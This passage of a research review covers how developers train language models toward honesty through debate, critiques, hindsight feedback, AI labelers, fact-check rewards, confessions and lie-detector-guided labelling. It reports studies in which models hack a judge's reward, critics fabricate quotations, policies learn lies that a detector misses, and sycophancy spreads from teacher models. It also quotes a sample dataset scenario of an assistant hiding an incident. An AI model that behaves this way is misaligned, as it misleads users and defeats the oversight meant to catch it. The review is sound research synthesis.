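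Help from AI also made people less likely to correct its mistakes. In one version, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The share of all questions on which people would have corrected Sonnet therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%. On Liar's Bench, a set of questions about deceptive models, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time when Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first and a right one lower, even though they couldn't see the ranking.

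In another version, Google's Gemini divided each task into parts and was supposed to leave the uncertain ones to people. On one set of factual questions, it filled in 96% of the parts itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The assistants may have been weaker than necessary because they couldn't search the web. That could explain part of a 26-point drop in accuracy on one factual dataset when people saw Sonnet's candidates. The researchers also describe their comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Even so, a developer who measured only overall accuracy would miss that labelers were catching fewer of the model's errors. Neither this study nor the earlier one by Jain and colleagues trained a model on the judgments it measured.

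### Critiques of an answer

A developer can have an AI model point out possible flaws to labelers instead of giving them an answer to compare with. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes the early evidence. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes included invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics, but wrote answers that were harder to criticize.

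According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, a model that McAleese and colleagues tested, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the model alone. Having a labeler help a critic model may therefore raise costs without improving accuracy.

Critiquing can also save time. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people either answered exam questions, assessed an AI model's answers, or assessed its critiques of answers. On an English test, they took 22 minutes to answer the questions and 15 to assess the model's critiques. On math questions, a small AI model was right 46% of the time. People were right 53% of the time when they critiqued its answers and 56% when they critiqued its critiques. These results again concern judgments and don't show how people would do against a critic trying to mislead them.

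Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge, using weaker AI models as judges in place of people. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and another copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better after hearing the critic than after hearing only the proposer's defense. In those three, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, with little change in how often it rejected right ones.

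In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge summarized the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check for both problems before paying for critiques. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the judge, so a single critique provided most of the benefit at a lower cost.

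### Debate between models

In a debate, two models usually argue for opposing answers, and a judge with less knowledge decides which answer is right. Debate should help if a false claim is harder to defend against an opponent than a true one. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer with no opponent.

The results of debate experiments have depended on who debates and what the judge can see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that non-expert judges became more accurate when skilled people replaced weak AI debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between AI models improved judgments on questions about a passage the judge couldn't read. In consultancy, where only one model argues, stronger models made judges less accurate because judges increasingly believed whatever the model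 argued.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker mentions an AI judge that believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. The follow-up work, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters with a form of DPO. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge became more accurate. The experiment measured the judge's accuracy but not the debaters' honesty.

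Debate has helped less when the judge can see all the relevant material, as in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting text that the judge couldn't see. Such quotes could still help hurried labelers, who don't have time to read most of a long passage.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological discoveries before and after a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers say this shows that the benefit carried over, but the increase has a p-value of 1.0, so it is no evidence of a benefit.

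Labelers who start with a firm belief may be harder to help. Michael and colleagues point out that their judges had no strong opinions before the debates. A labeler who learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon might trust whichever debater agreed with that belief.

### Training a model through debate

If debate helps a judge resist persuasion, it should also prevent a model from learning to fool that judge during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using one Gemini model to solve math problems and a weaker one to judge the solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward, r, was the share of votes in favor. In debate training, the solver model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the vote and earned 1 − r. A third version used an automatic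 answer check as the reward.

| Training | Best accuracy on new problems | As training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Automatic answer check | 77.3% | Accuracy had leveled off |

The critic closed 45% of the gap to the automatic check. The difference at the peak is only two percentage points, but keeping that accuracy as training continues matters more, because a developer without gold labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. With the judge alone, the solver learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or a critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. With a critic, the solver did not learn to do this.

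This updates earlier research on debate, which mostly measured how well a judge did with a fixed set of models. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) approximated training by selecting the most successful arguments. They found that adding a critic made answers more accurate, but optimizing the critic added little. Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit of debate appeared as training went on.

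Debate training also took more steps to reach peak accuracy, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. They also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because critics without a limit won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text.

Training made the model's solutions more accurate but did not make it honest as a critic. By the end of training, the critic rarely confirmed correct solutions, even when instructed to, because attacking them brought a higher reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The same model played both roles, so the training that improved its solutions also taught it to fabricate evidence against them. A developer who measured only the accuracy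 of the solutions would overlook this.

Kenton and colleagues measured whether final answers were correct, not whether the model believed them. They also warn that a judge may find persuasive arguments harder to resist in subjective areas than in mathematics, where questions have definite right answers.

### Feedback after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which shows labelers a simulated outcome of relying on an answer before asking for their preference.

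Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. The researchers score an outcome as 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the shopper's needs. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, calculated as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the chatbot falsely says that one television has 8K, the shopper expects a score of up to 1 and may rate the conversation highly. The purchase actually scores −1, while an honest answer would have led to 0. Delaying the rating until after the outcome therefore makes it favor the truth instead of the lie.

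The immediate rating depends on the outcome the labeler expects after reading the answer, so the chatbot can raise the rating by changing what the labeler believes. In hindsight simulation, a separate model generates the outcome without seeing the conversation. That model may make mistakes, but what the chatbot tells the shopper can't affect them.

The experiment used no human labels for training. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the shopper and the outcomes, and supplied 11,000 preferences for each type of consultation. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots trained on either immediate or hindsight preferences.

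| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome, so a developer could not have told from those ratings which one was misleading users. The difference also appeared outside shopping. On a hallucination benchmark, average accuracy was 44% for the original model, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after training on hindsight feedback.

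Of the experiments that trained a model, this one comes closest to measuring honesty. Whenever the chatbot claimed a feature that a product lacked, it contradicted information it had, like the assistant in their later study. But the main results are shoppers' outcomes and ratings, so readers have to infer how often the chatbot made such claims. Because a simulated shopper supplied the preferences, the experiment also doesn't test how well real labelers would judge with hindsight.

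Simulating outcomes takes more computation but avoids waiting for real ones or exposing people to harm. It works only if the outcome reveals the lie. In the test with people, shoppers who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have found out if the chatbot had wrongly told them that no television was suitable. Someone who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may also never learn that it isn't.

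## Can AI labelers and automatic fact checks replace human labels?

AI labelers cost a tiny fraction of what human labelers cost, and developers already use them for much of their preference data. But they can be poor judges of truth without an answer key, and models trained on AI-written answers can pick up habits from the models that wrote them, even when nobody sees those habits in the data. Automatic fact checks reward truth more directly, but only for claims that a source or a program can verify.

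### What AI labels cost and what they miss

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that a language model makes the comparisons. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent (2024) compared the cost of the two methods. They had GPT-3.5 compare nine answers to each of 18,500 prompts. For each pair, it reasoned about both answers before scoring them, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. Averaging the scores to pick the winner offsets any tendency to favor an answer because of its position.

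Labeling all nine answers this way cost ¥0.32 per prompt. Having three people judge a single pair cost ¥6.3. Nine answers make 36 pairs, which would cost about ¥227 at that price, although the paper's total is about ¥150. Human labels therefore cost roughly 470 to 710 times as much as AI labels. For all 18,500 prompts, AI labels come to about ¥6,000, compared with ¥2.8 million to ¥4.2 million for human labels.

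Human evaluators then checked 500 of the AI labels for each main type of prompt, leaving out ties. The last column of the table shows the results when GPT-3.5 also had the right answers to math and multiple-choice problems.

| Type of prompt | Accuracy without answer key | Accuracy with answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Math | 56% | 80% |
| Open questions | 78% | No key used |
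| Other tasks, such as summaries | 57% | No key used |
| All | 59% | 68% |

Without an answer key, GPT-3.5 did no better than a coin toss at grading multiple-choice problems, because it tended to score detailed, polished answers higher than correct ones. This is a systematic label error, so asking the same model again wouldn't fix it.

The error carried over to a 13-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on these labels. Evaluators preferred its answers to the original model's, with a win rate of 58%. But the share of answers they found satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful, fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. For example, the original model supplied the next line of a classical Chinese poem when asked, but the trained model added a long explanation that described the poem inaccurately.

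The drop in satisfaction amounts to 11 answers out of 240, which could be due to chance. But the average score on four tests of knowledge, math and coding also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps.

GPT-3.5 checked each final answer against the answer key and ranked every right answer above every wrong one. It compared reasoning only between right answers, and pairs of wrong answers were not used in training. This added ¥0.03 per prompt. The model trained on these labels kept its benchmark average at 47.3, and evaluators found 65% of its answers satisfactory. It still won 57% of comparisons with the original model. The researchers also added 1,000 harmful prompts to this version, but a test without them gave similar benchmark results.

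GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer judges make fewer mistakes of this kind. But someone still has to produce the answer key, which is a set of gold labels. Li and colleagues mostly used public datasets that came with answers. They warn that even a much stronger judge would only partly solve the problem, since it can't check every detail of an answer.

### A rule instead of a judge

A developer can also label preference pairs without having anyone, human or AI, compare the answers. The developers of OLMo 3, the fully open model, did this for about half of the preference data for its 7-billion-parameter chat version. The data had three parts:

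- In 125,000 pairs, a rule decided the label. Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion, wrote every rejected one.
- In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from the output of 23 open models.
- The remaining 10,000 pairs came from conversations with several turns.

The larger-model rule rests on the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to this hypothesis, a model can learn from the difference between a better and a worse answer, even if the better one is no better than what the model already writes. *Olmo 3* reports supporting evidence from its reasoning model. The model's average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5 when the developers trained it to imitate the larger model's answers, but rose to 72.9 when they used DPO to contrast those answers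 with the smaller model's.

The rule costs nothing beyond generating the answers, but it rewards every difference between the two models, including those that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how large this problem is. Suppose the larger model uses bold type in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who sees only the formatting, guesses that the answer with bold type is the chosen one, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it would be right this often:

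share of correct guesses = 1/2 + 1/2 · | p_C − p_R |

Here p_C is how often the chosen model shows a feature, and p_R is how often the rejected model does. In the example, the guesses are right 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this share, so training keeps rewarding the policy for bold type. If many models write the answers, the model that uses more bold type in a pair will sometimes be chosen and sometimes rejected, so the differences partly cancel, unless better models generally use more bold type.

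Real pairs of models can differ by this much. Qwen3-4B gave longer answers than Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of cases. Answers from two OLMo 2 models hardly differed in length, but on math problems, a simple classifier could often tell them apart by formatting alone. It separated another pair's answers perfectly.

Curci and colleagues also trained models on such data. A small OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks after training on answers that many models wrote and an AI judge ranked. It lost an average of 0.1 points after training on answers from a fixed pair of models. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it gained 4.5 points with the judged data and 0.3 with the fixed-pair data.

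These results conflict with the gains in *Olmo 3*, but the two studies use such different models, prompts and tests that neither settles the matter. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether removing the stylistic differences would improve results. As an indirect test, they drew answers from nine models without a judge. Three of the four models they trained did better than with a fixed pair, but all four gained much less than with judged data.

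### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

A model can also learn a difference in honesty from the larger-model rule. Blank, Ying and colleagues at Stanford and Columbia studied this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, a simulated user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer.

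For OLMo 3, this rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. The increase depended on the kind of objection. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, so the rate had little room to rise, and it was 96.7% afterward.

The researchers found no obvious cause in the preference data. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn. The user corrected the model on a factual matter in just 11 pairs, and none of those rewarded it for abandoning a right answer. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, then rated how strongly each answer in the dataset endorsed the user's view. About 6% of both the chosen and the rejected answers agreed with the user. In 3,761 pairs, exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false belief, and that answer was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

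Judged by their content, these labels favored correcting the user by more than eight to one. If that rate held for every such pair, the bias statistic B in Shapira and colleagues' theory would be log(0.106 / 0.894), or −2.1, which predicts a less sycophantic model. The theory doesn't cover habits that a model learns from unrelated prompts.

The larger-model rule accounted for most of the increase. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 21%. Training only on the rule-labeled pairs produced a rate of 35% according to the paper's main text, and 38.1% according to its detailed results. When the researchers reversed the rule's labels, so that the smaller model's answers were marked as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

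Reversing the labels isn't practical, because it also teaches the model to write like a much weaker one. The model's accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell from 56% to 39%, partly because a fifth of its answers no longer named an option that the scoring program could read.

### Why the choice of teachers matters

Blank and colleagues tested whether a trained model picks up its sycophancy from the models that write the answers, which they call teachers. They made 15 versions of the data with different pairs of teachers and trained a new model on each. The best predictor of a trained model's sycophancy was the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen teacher's sycophancy rate to the rejected teacher's, which explained about three quarters of the variation between trained models. The table shows six of the pairs, with each teacher's sycophancy rate in brackets. The model had a sycophancy rate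 of 12.5% before this training.

| Teacher for chosen answers | Teacher for rejected answers | Log of the ratio | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 0.1 | 21.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
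| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The ratio matters because of how DPO works. If one teacher writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels for an answer y is:

log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

Here p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the chosen and the rejected teacher write that answer. A kind of answer that both teachers rarely write still gets a high reward if the rejected teacher writes it much less often. This is how a model can become nearly three times as sycophantic as the more sycophantic of its two teachers, as in the first row. The formula doesn't explain how the sycophancy spreads to conversations in which a user objects, which are almost absent from the data.

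In most of these model families, the larger model is also more sycophantic, so the correlation could partly reflect size or ability. The OLMo 2 models help separate sycophancy from size and ability, because the smaller model is more sycophantic. Choosing the smaller model's answers made the trained model more sycophantic, and choosing the larger model's answers left it about the same, which supports the researchers' explanation. In the third row, however, the trained model's rate rose by nine points although the two teachers were almost equally sycophantic, so something besides the teachers' sycophancy must contribute.

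Six training objectives other than DPO that learn from good and bad answers also produced rates of 32% or more, though one of these results means little because the trained model often failed to give a readable answer. A developer who has chosen a sycophantic teacher therefore can't avoid the effect by switching to a different preference method. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced a lower rate, 21%.

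### Filtering the data did not help

Blank and colleagues looked for a small set of training pairs that might have caused the sycophancy, which a developer could then remove. They measured how the model's internal activations changed between SFT and DPO on questions where a user objects, then searched for pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in the same direction. Removing the 60,000 most suspect pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although in earlier work removing 30,000 had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior.

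A second method ranked the pairs by how well they matched an instruction to yield to social pressure. If some pairs contributed more to sycophancy than others, training on the 25,000 highest-ranked pairs should have produced a much more sycophantic model than training on 25,000 random pairs. Sycophancy differed by at most three percentage points.

The habit seems to come from pairs across the whole dataset, each contributing a little. With 10,000 random pairs from the larger-model rule, the trained model's rate was 14%, and with 50,000 it was 27%. About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official OLMo 3 model, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the full dataset at random and see no improvement. Paying an expensive labeler to recheck individual pairs wouldn't help either, since each label looks right by itself.

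Changing the teacher models can reduce sycophancy. The open model Tülu 3 was trained on preference data from a large pool of models, with GPT judging the answers, and its sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When the researchers used the same SFT model and prompts but had Qwen3-32B write the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the rate rose to 27%.

Using an AI judge with a varied pool of models doesn't guarantee that sycophancy won't rise. The GPT-judged half of the OLMo 3 data still raised it from 12% to 21%, possibly because judges tend to choose answers from more capable models, which are often more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teacher models with similar sycophancy rates. Measuring those rates takes only questions with known answers and some scripted objections, so it costs far less than relabeling the data.

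The experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and only multiple-choice questions. They did not measure what the models represented as true. A model that gives the right answer and then drops it when asked "Are you sure?" is probably contradicting what it represents as true, but it might have taken the question as evidence against its answer.

### How a judge's instructions can reward agreement

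An AI labeler follows written instructions, called a rubric, which can reward agreement without mentioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on scores from an AI judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and courtesy, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." For comparison, they also wrote an opposing rubric for each value, which usually rewarded accuracy and a readiness to disagree.

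They trained a separate model on each rubric for 1,000 steps, then gave each model about 3,300 messages designed to invite undue agreement. The table shows how often the models agreed when they should have corrected or challenged the user.

| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasizes the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasizes the opposite | 36.93% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is small, at 2.95 percentage points, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at six points. The average gap grew during training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500, and was still widening when training stopped. Emphasizing a value added only two points compared with the neutral rubric.

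The researchers chose the values to make an effect as likely as possible. They began with 3,602 values from a study of real conversations with AI. An AI model rated how likely each value was to lead a judge to reward sycophancy. For each of the 200 highest-rated values, the same model then predicted which answers a judge with that value would prefer in 20 scenarios. The final 20 values came from the 50 whose predicted choices most reliably favored the sycophantic answer.

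When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random values, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. Emphasizing "realistic expectations" or "intellectual objectivity" made models less sycophantic. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can teach sycophancy, but not that rubrics usually do. It also suggests an easy check before using the judge's scores, which is to see which answer the judge prefers in pairs where a user is wrong.

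The study used one small model and one training method. It compared rubrics with each other, not with human labelers, so it can't show whether an AI judge rewards agreement more or less than people do.

### Labels from fact checks

Judges can be swayed by style and manners because they are asked which answer is better, whereas an automatic fact check only compares how many errors the answers contain. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) split each answer into separate claims and had a program check them against Wikipedia. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers with a larger share of supported claims. The resulting model's factual error rate was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions than that of a chat model of the same size trained with ordinary RLHF.

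They also tried a version that needs no reference text. It turns each claim in a response into a question, asks the model that question many times, and counts how often the same answer comes back. The response whose claims the model repeats most consistently is labeled as preferred. These labels reward a model for saying what it represents as true, which is closer to rewarding honesty than a comparison with Wikipedia is. But they would also reinforce a myth that the model repeats every time.

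*FLAME*, by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), applied fact checks to general instruction following. The researchers found that ordinary preference training can increase false claims because it rewards longer, more detailed answers. They therefore combined the reward for following instructions with a reward for factual accuracy, but only on prompts that call for facts.

Neither method would catch an answer that misleads with true statements, such as the remark that astronauts have photographed the Great Wall from space. Leaving an inconvenient fact out of an answer can even raise the share of its claims that are supported.

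### Rewards for admitting ignorance

A fact check that only counts right answers encourages guessing, because a wrong guess costs no more than saying "I don't know." In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed this by giving a right answer a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. That is above zero only when p is more than 50%, so the model does best by abstaining whenever it is less sure than that. With a penalty of c for wrong answers, the threshold becomes:

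p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above 75%. By changing the penalty, a developer can set a higher threshold for medical questions than for trivia without collecting new labels. In the experiments, models trained with the three-level reward gave fewer false answers than models whose reward treated abstentions and errors alike.

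This kind of training discourages a model from presenting guesses as knowledge, which is a form of dishonesty. It has less effect on confident errors, since a model that assigns a 90% probability to a myth will still state it. It also requires questions with known answers. A model may learn to admit ignorance on short factual questions but not when giving long advice.

### Separately rewarded confessions

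In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to reward honesty without first making every answer truthful. They had a version of GPT-5 answer a prompt as usual and then write a confession reporting whether it had followed its instructions and where it had cut corners or was unsure. An AI judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the original answer.

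The answer and the confession are scored separately so that admitting a fault doesn't reduce the model's reward. Suppose a fabricated source raises an answer's reward by 0.3. If one score covered both, a model that confessed would risk losing the 0.3. With separate scores, it keeps the 0.3 and gets a further reward for admitting that it made up the source. The researchers report that the model often confessed when its answer had broken a rule or misled the user, and that training made its confessions modestly more honest.

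Because of this separation, confession training does nothing to stop the model from fabricating the source. The user still reads the original answer, so the confession helps only if the developer or another program reads it and acts on it. If the developer used confessions to lower the reward for bad answers, the model would again have a reason not to confess.

The judge must also recognize an honest confession. That is easy in tests where the researchers have planted a temptation and know what to look for. In ordinary use, a judge that can't tell whether an answer is false may also accept a confession that leaves the falsehood out. And a confession won't reveal a falsehood that the model learned as true, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

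## Can a lie detector choose which answers an expensive labeler sees?

If most answers are honest, an expensive labeler who checks them at random spends most of the time confirming honest ones. A lie detector could instead pick out suspicious answers for the labeler to check. In experiments with simulated labelers, this approach made some models honest and taught others to tell lies that the detector missed. The outcome depended mainly on how many lies the detector caught, which training method the researchers used, and how far training could move the model from its reference model. Some evidence also suggests that detectors miss most of the lies a model tells without being instructed to.

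### How the method works

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a method they call SOLiD, for scalable oversight via lie detectors. It assumes two kinds of labelers. Low-cost labelers prefer a deceptive answer to a truthful one unless they notice the deception, while high-cost labelers recognize deception and reject it. The method has four steps:

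1. High-cost labelers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer trains a detector on these answers. The detector reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes an answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is deceptive.
3. The detector scores every answer in a much larger dataset. Answers above a chosen threshold go to high-cost labelers, and the rest go to low-cost ones.
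4. The developer uses the resulting preference pairs to train the model with DPO, or to train a reward model for GRPO.

The threshold determines the detector's true positive rate, which is the share of deceptive answers it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of honest answers it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 68% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of honest answers, and about 91% when it flagged 1%. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over 10% of honest answers.

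SOLiD's detector affects only the labels, so the method is less direct than the penalty Papadatos and Freedman tested, which subtracted a probe's score from the reward. A lie that gets past the detector goes to a labeler who prefers it to the truth, so undetected lies earn the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge this problem, but they studied the method because they expect developers to adopt something like it to save money.

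### DolusChat and its simulated labelers

To test SOLiD, Cundy and Gleave had AI models write DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the assistant is an entertainment app that, according to its log, recommended age-inappropriate content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual happened recently. The assistant describes the incident in the truthful answer, and in the deceptive one it says that everything has been normal and usage is up 12%.

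The researchers count an answer as deceptive only if the preceding text directly contradicts it. A false answer is therefore good evidence of dishonesty, as with the shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues studied.

The researchers used 5% of the examples for the detector, 5% for testing and the remaining 58,500 for preference training. A formula simulated both kinds of labelers, so no person labeled the preference pairs. It gave a truthful answer a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an undetected lie is preferred to a truthful answer with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%, and a detected lie with probability σ(−1 − 1), or 12%.

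The paper gives 5% for the second figure, which doesn't follow from its stated rewards. A reward difference of 3 would produce 5%, but that is the difference between a detected lie and an undetected one. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same rewards in their follow-up study and give 12%. If the training used the stated rewards, the mistake affects only the paper's description of the labels. With the correct figure, 12% of the labels favor the lie even when the detector is perfect, and 24% do when it catches 80% of lies.

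These rewards also determine when lying pays. If a policy can't tell which of its lies the detector will catch, the average reward for a lie is:

2 − 3 × true positive rate

When the detector catches more than a third of lies, the expected reward for lying is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth. But if the policy can tell which lies the detector will miss, it can choose those lies and earn 2, however rare they are.

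### When training produced honest models

Cundy and Gleave ran most of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave deceptive answers to 22% of the test prompts before further training. The table shows three of the models they trained, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Training method | True positive rate of the detector | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
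| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the change from honest to deceptive was abrupt. The models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time once the true positive rate fell below about 75%, although other passages in the paper put the change nearer 70% or 60%. The detector used in training missed nearly all of these lies. A policy that couldn't predict the detector would gain reward by lying only if the true positive rate were below one third, which is far lower than any of these thresholds. The deceptive models had therefore learned to tell lies that the detector tended to miss.

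With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. In GRPO, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt and learns which of them the reward model scores highest. DPO trains on one fixed pair per prompt, which makes it harder for the policy to learn how detected lies differ from undetected ones.

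Models trained with DPO may also have stayed honest partly because DPO optimizes less effectively. Cundy and Gleave say that DPO usually performs worse than methods like GRPO, though by less than it did here. DolusChat doesn't measure how useful an answer is, so the experiment can't show how much usefulness a developer would give up by choosing DPO. DPO also doesn't prevent dishonest habits in general, since it made OLMo 3 much more sycophantic.

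The reported rates of deception are probably too low. An AI judge, GPT-4o, classified the answers under instructions that offered a simple choice between truthful and deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared these instructions with stricter ones that explicitly count omitting important details as deception. They tested both on 200 answers from a model they had trained with a detector that caught 70% of lies. The judge classified 57.5% of the answers as deceptive under the original instructions and 74% under the stricter ones. A person who labeled the 33 disputed answers without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter one on 28. The researchers did not repeat the comparison for DPO.

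### Why the KL coefficient matters

Cundy and Gleave found that a lower KL coefficient β made GRPO models more deceptive when the detector was mediocre. When the detector's true positive rate was about 70% and β was below 0.05, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies. Deception fell toward zero as β rose. When the true positive rate was about 90%, β made much less difference. For DPO models, β had no significant effect.

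The formula for the optimal policy shows why β matters. Suppose the reference model tells an undetected lie once in 1,000 answers and otherwise tells the truth. If the reward is 1 higher for the lie than for the truth, the optimal policy lies 0.7% of the time at β = 0.5, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1.

The researchers used β = 0.1 by default. At that setting, a reward model that had learned the rewards exactly should have led to frequent lying even with a good detector, but they suggest that theirs had not learned them exactly. When the detector catches 70% of the lies in 58,500 pairs, the reward model has about 17,500 undetected lies to learn from. At 90%, it has only about 5,900, which may be too few for it to learn what undetected lies have in common.

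To test this idea, Cundy and Gleave trained another reward model on each answer's exact reward instead of preference labels. GRPO models trained with it became honest only when the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. A more capable reward model therefore made the method less safe, because it learned more about what the detector missed.

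Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation. As the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that this reward model recognized rose only from about 35% to 55%, yet the policy's rate of deception rose from about 25% to 90%. Exponential weighting could explain some of that increase, since in the example above, doubling the reward gap from 0.5 to 1 at β = 0.1 raises the rate of lying from 13% to 96%.

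A developer can keep β high to reduce the risk, but this also limits what the model learns from the rest of its training. Cundy and Gleave question whether the β values they used are practical for the largest models, since reasoning models are being trained with lower and lower values.

### Would random checks work as well?

SOLiD saves money only if it needs fewer high-cost labels than checking answers at random. The number it needs is:

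high-cost labels = n / f + N × ( TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f) )

Here f is the share of answers that are deceptive, n is the number of lies needed to train the detector, and N is the number of answers in the preference data. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The first term is the number of answers that must be checked at random to find n lies. The second is the number of answers that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly.

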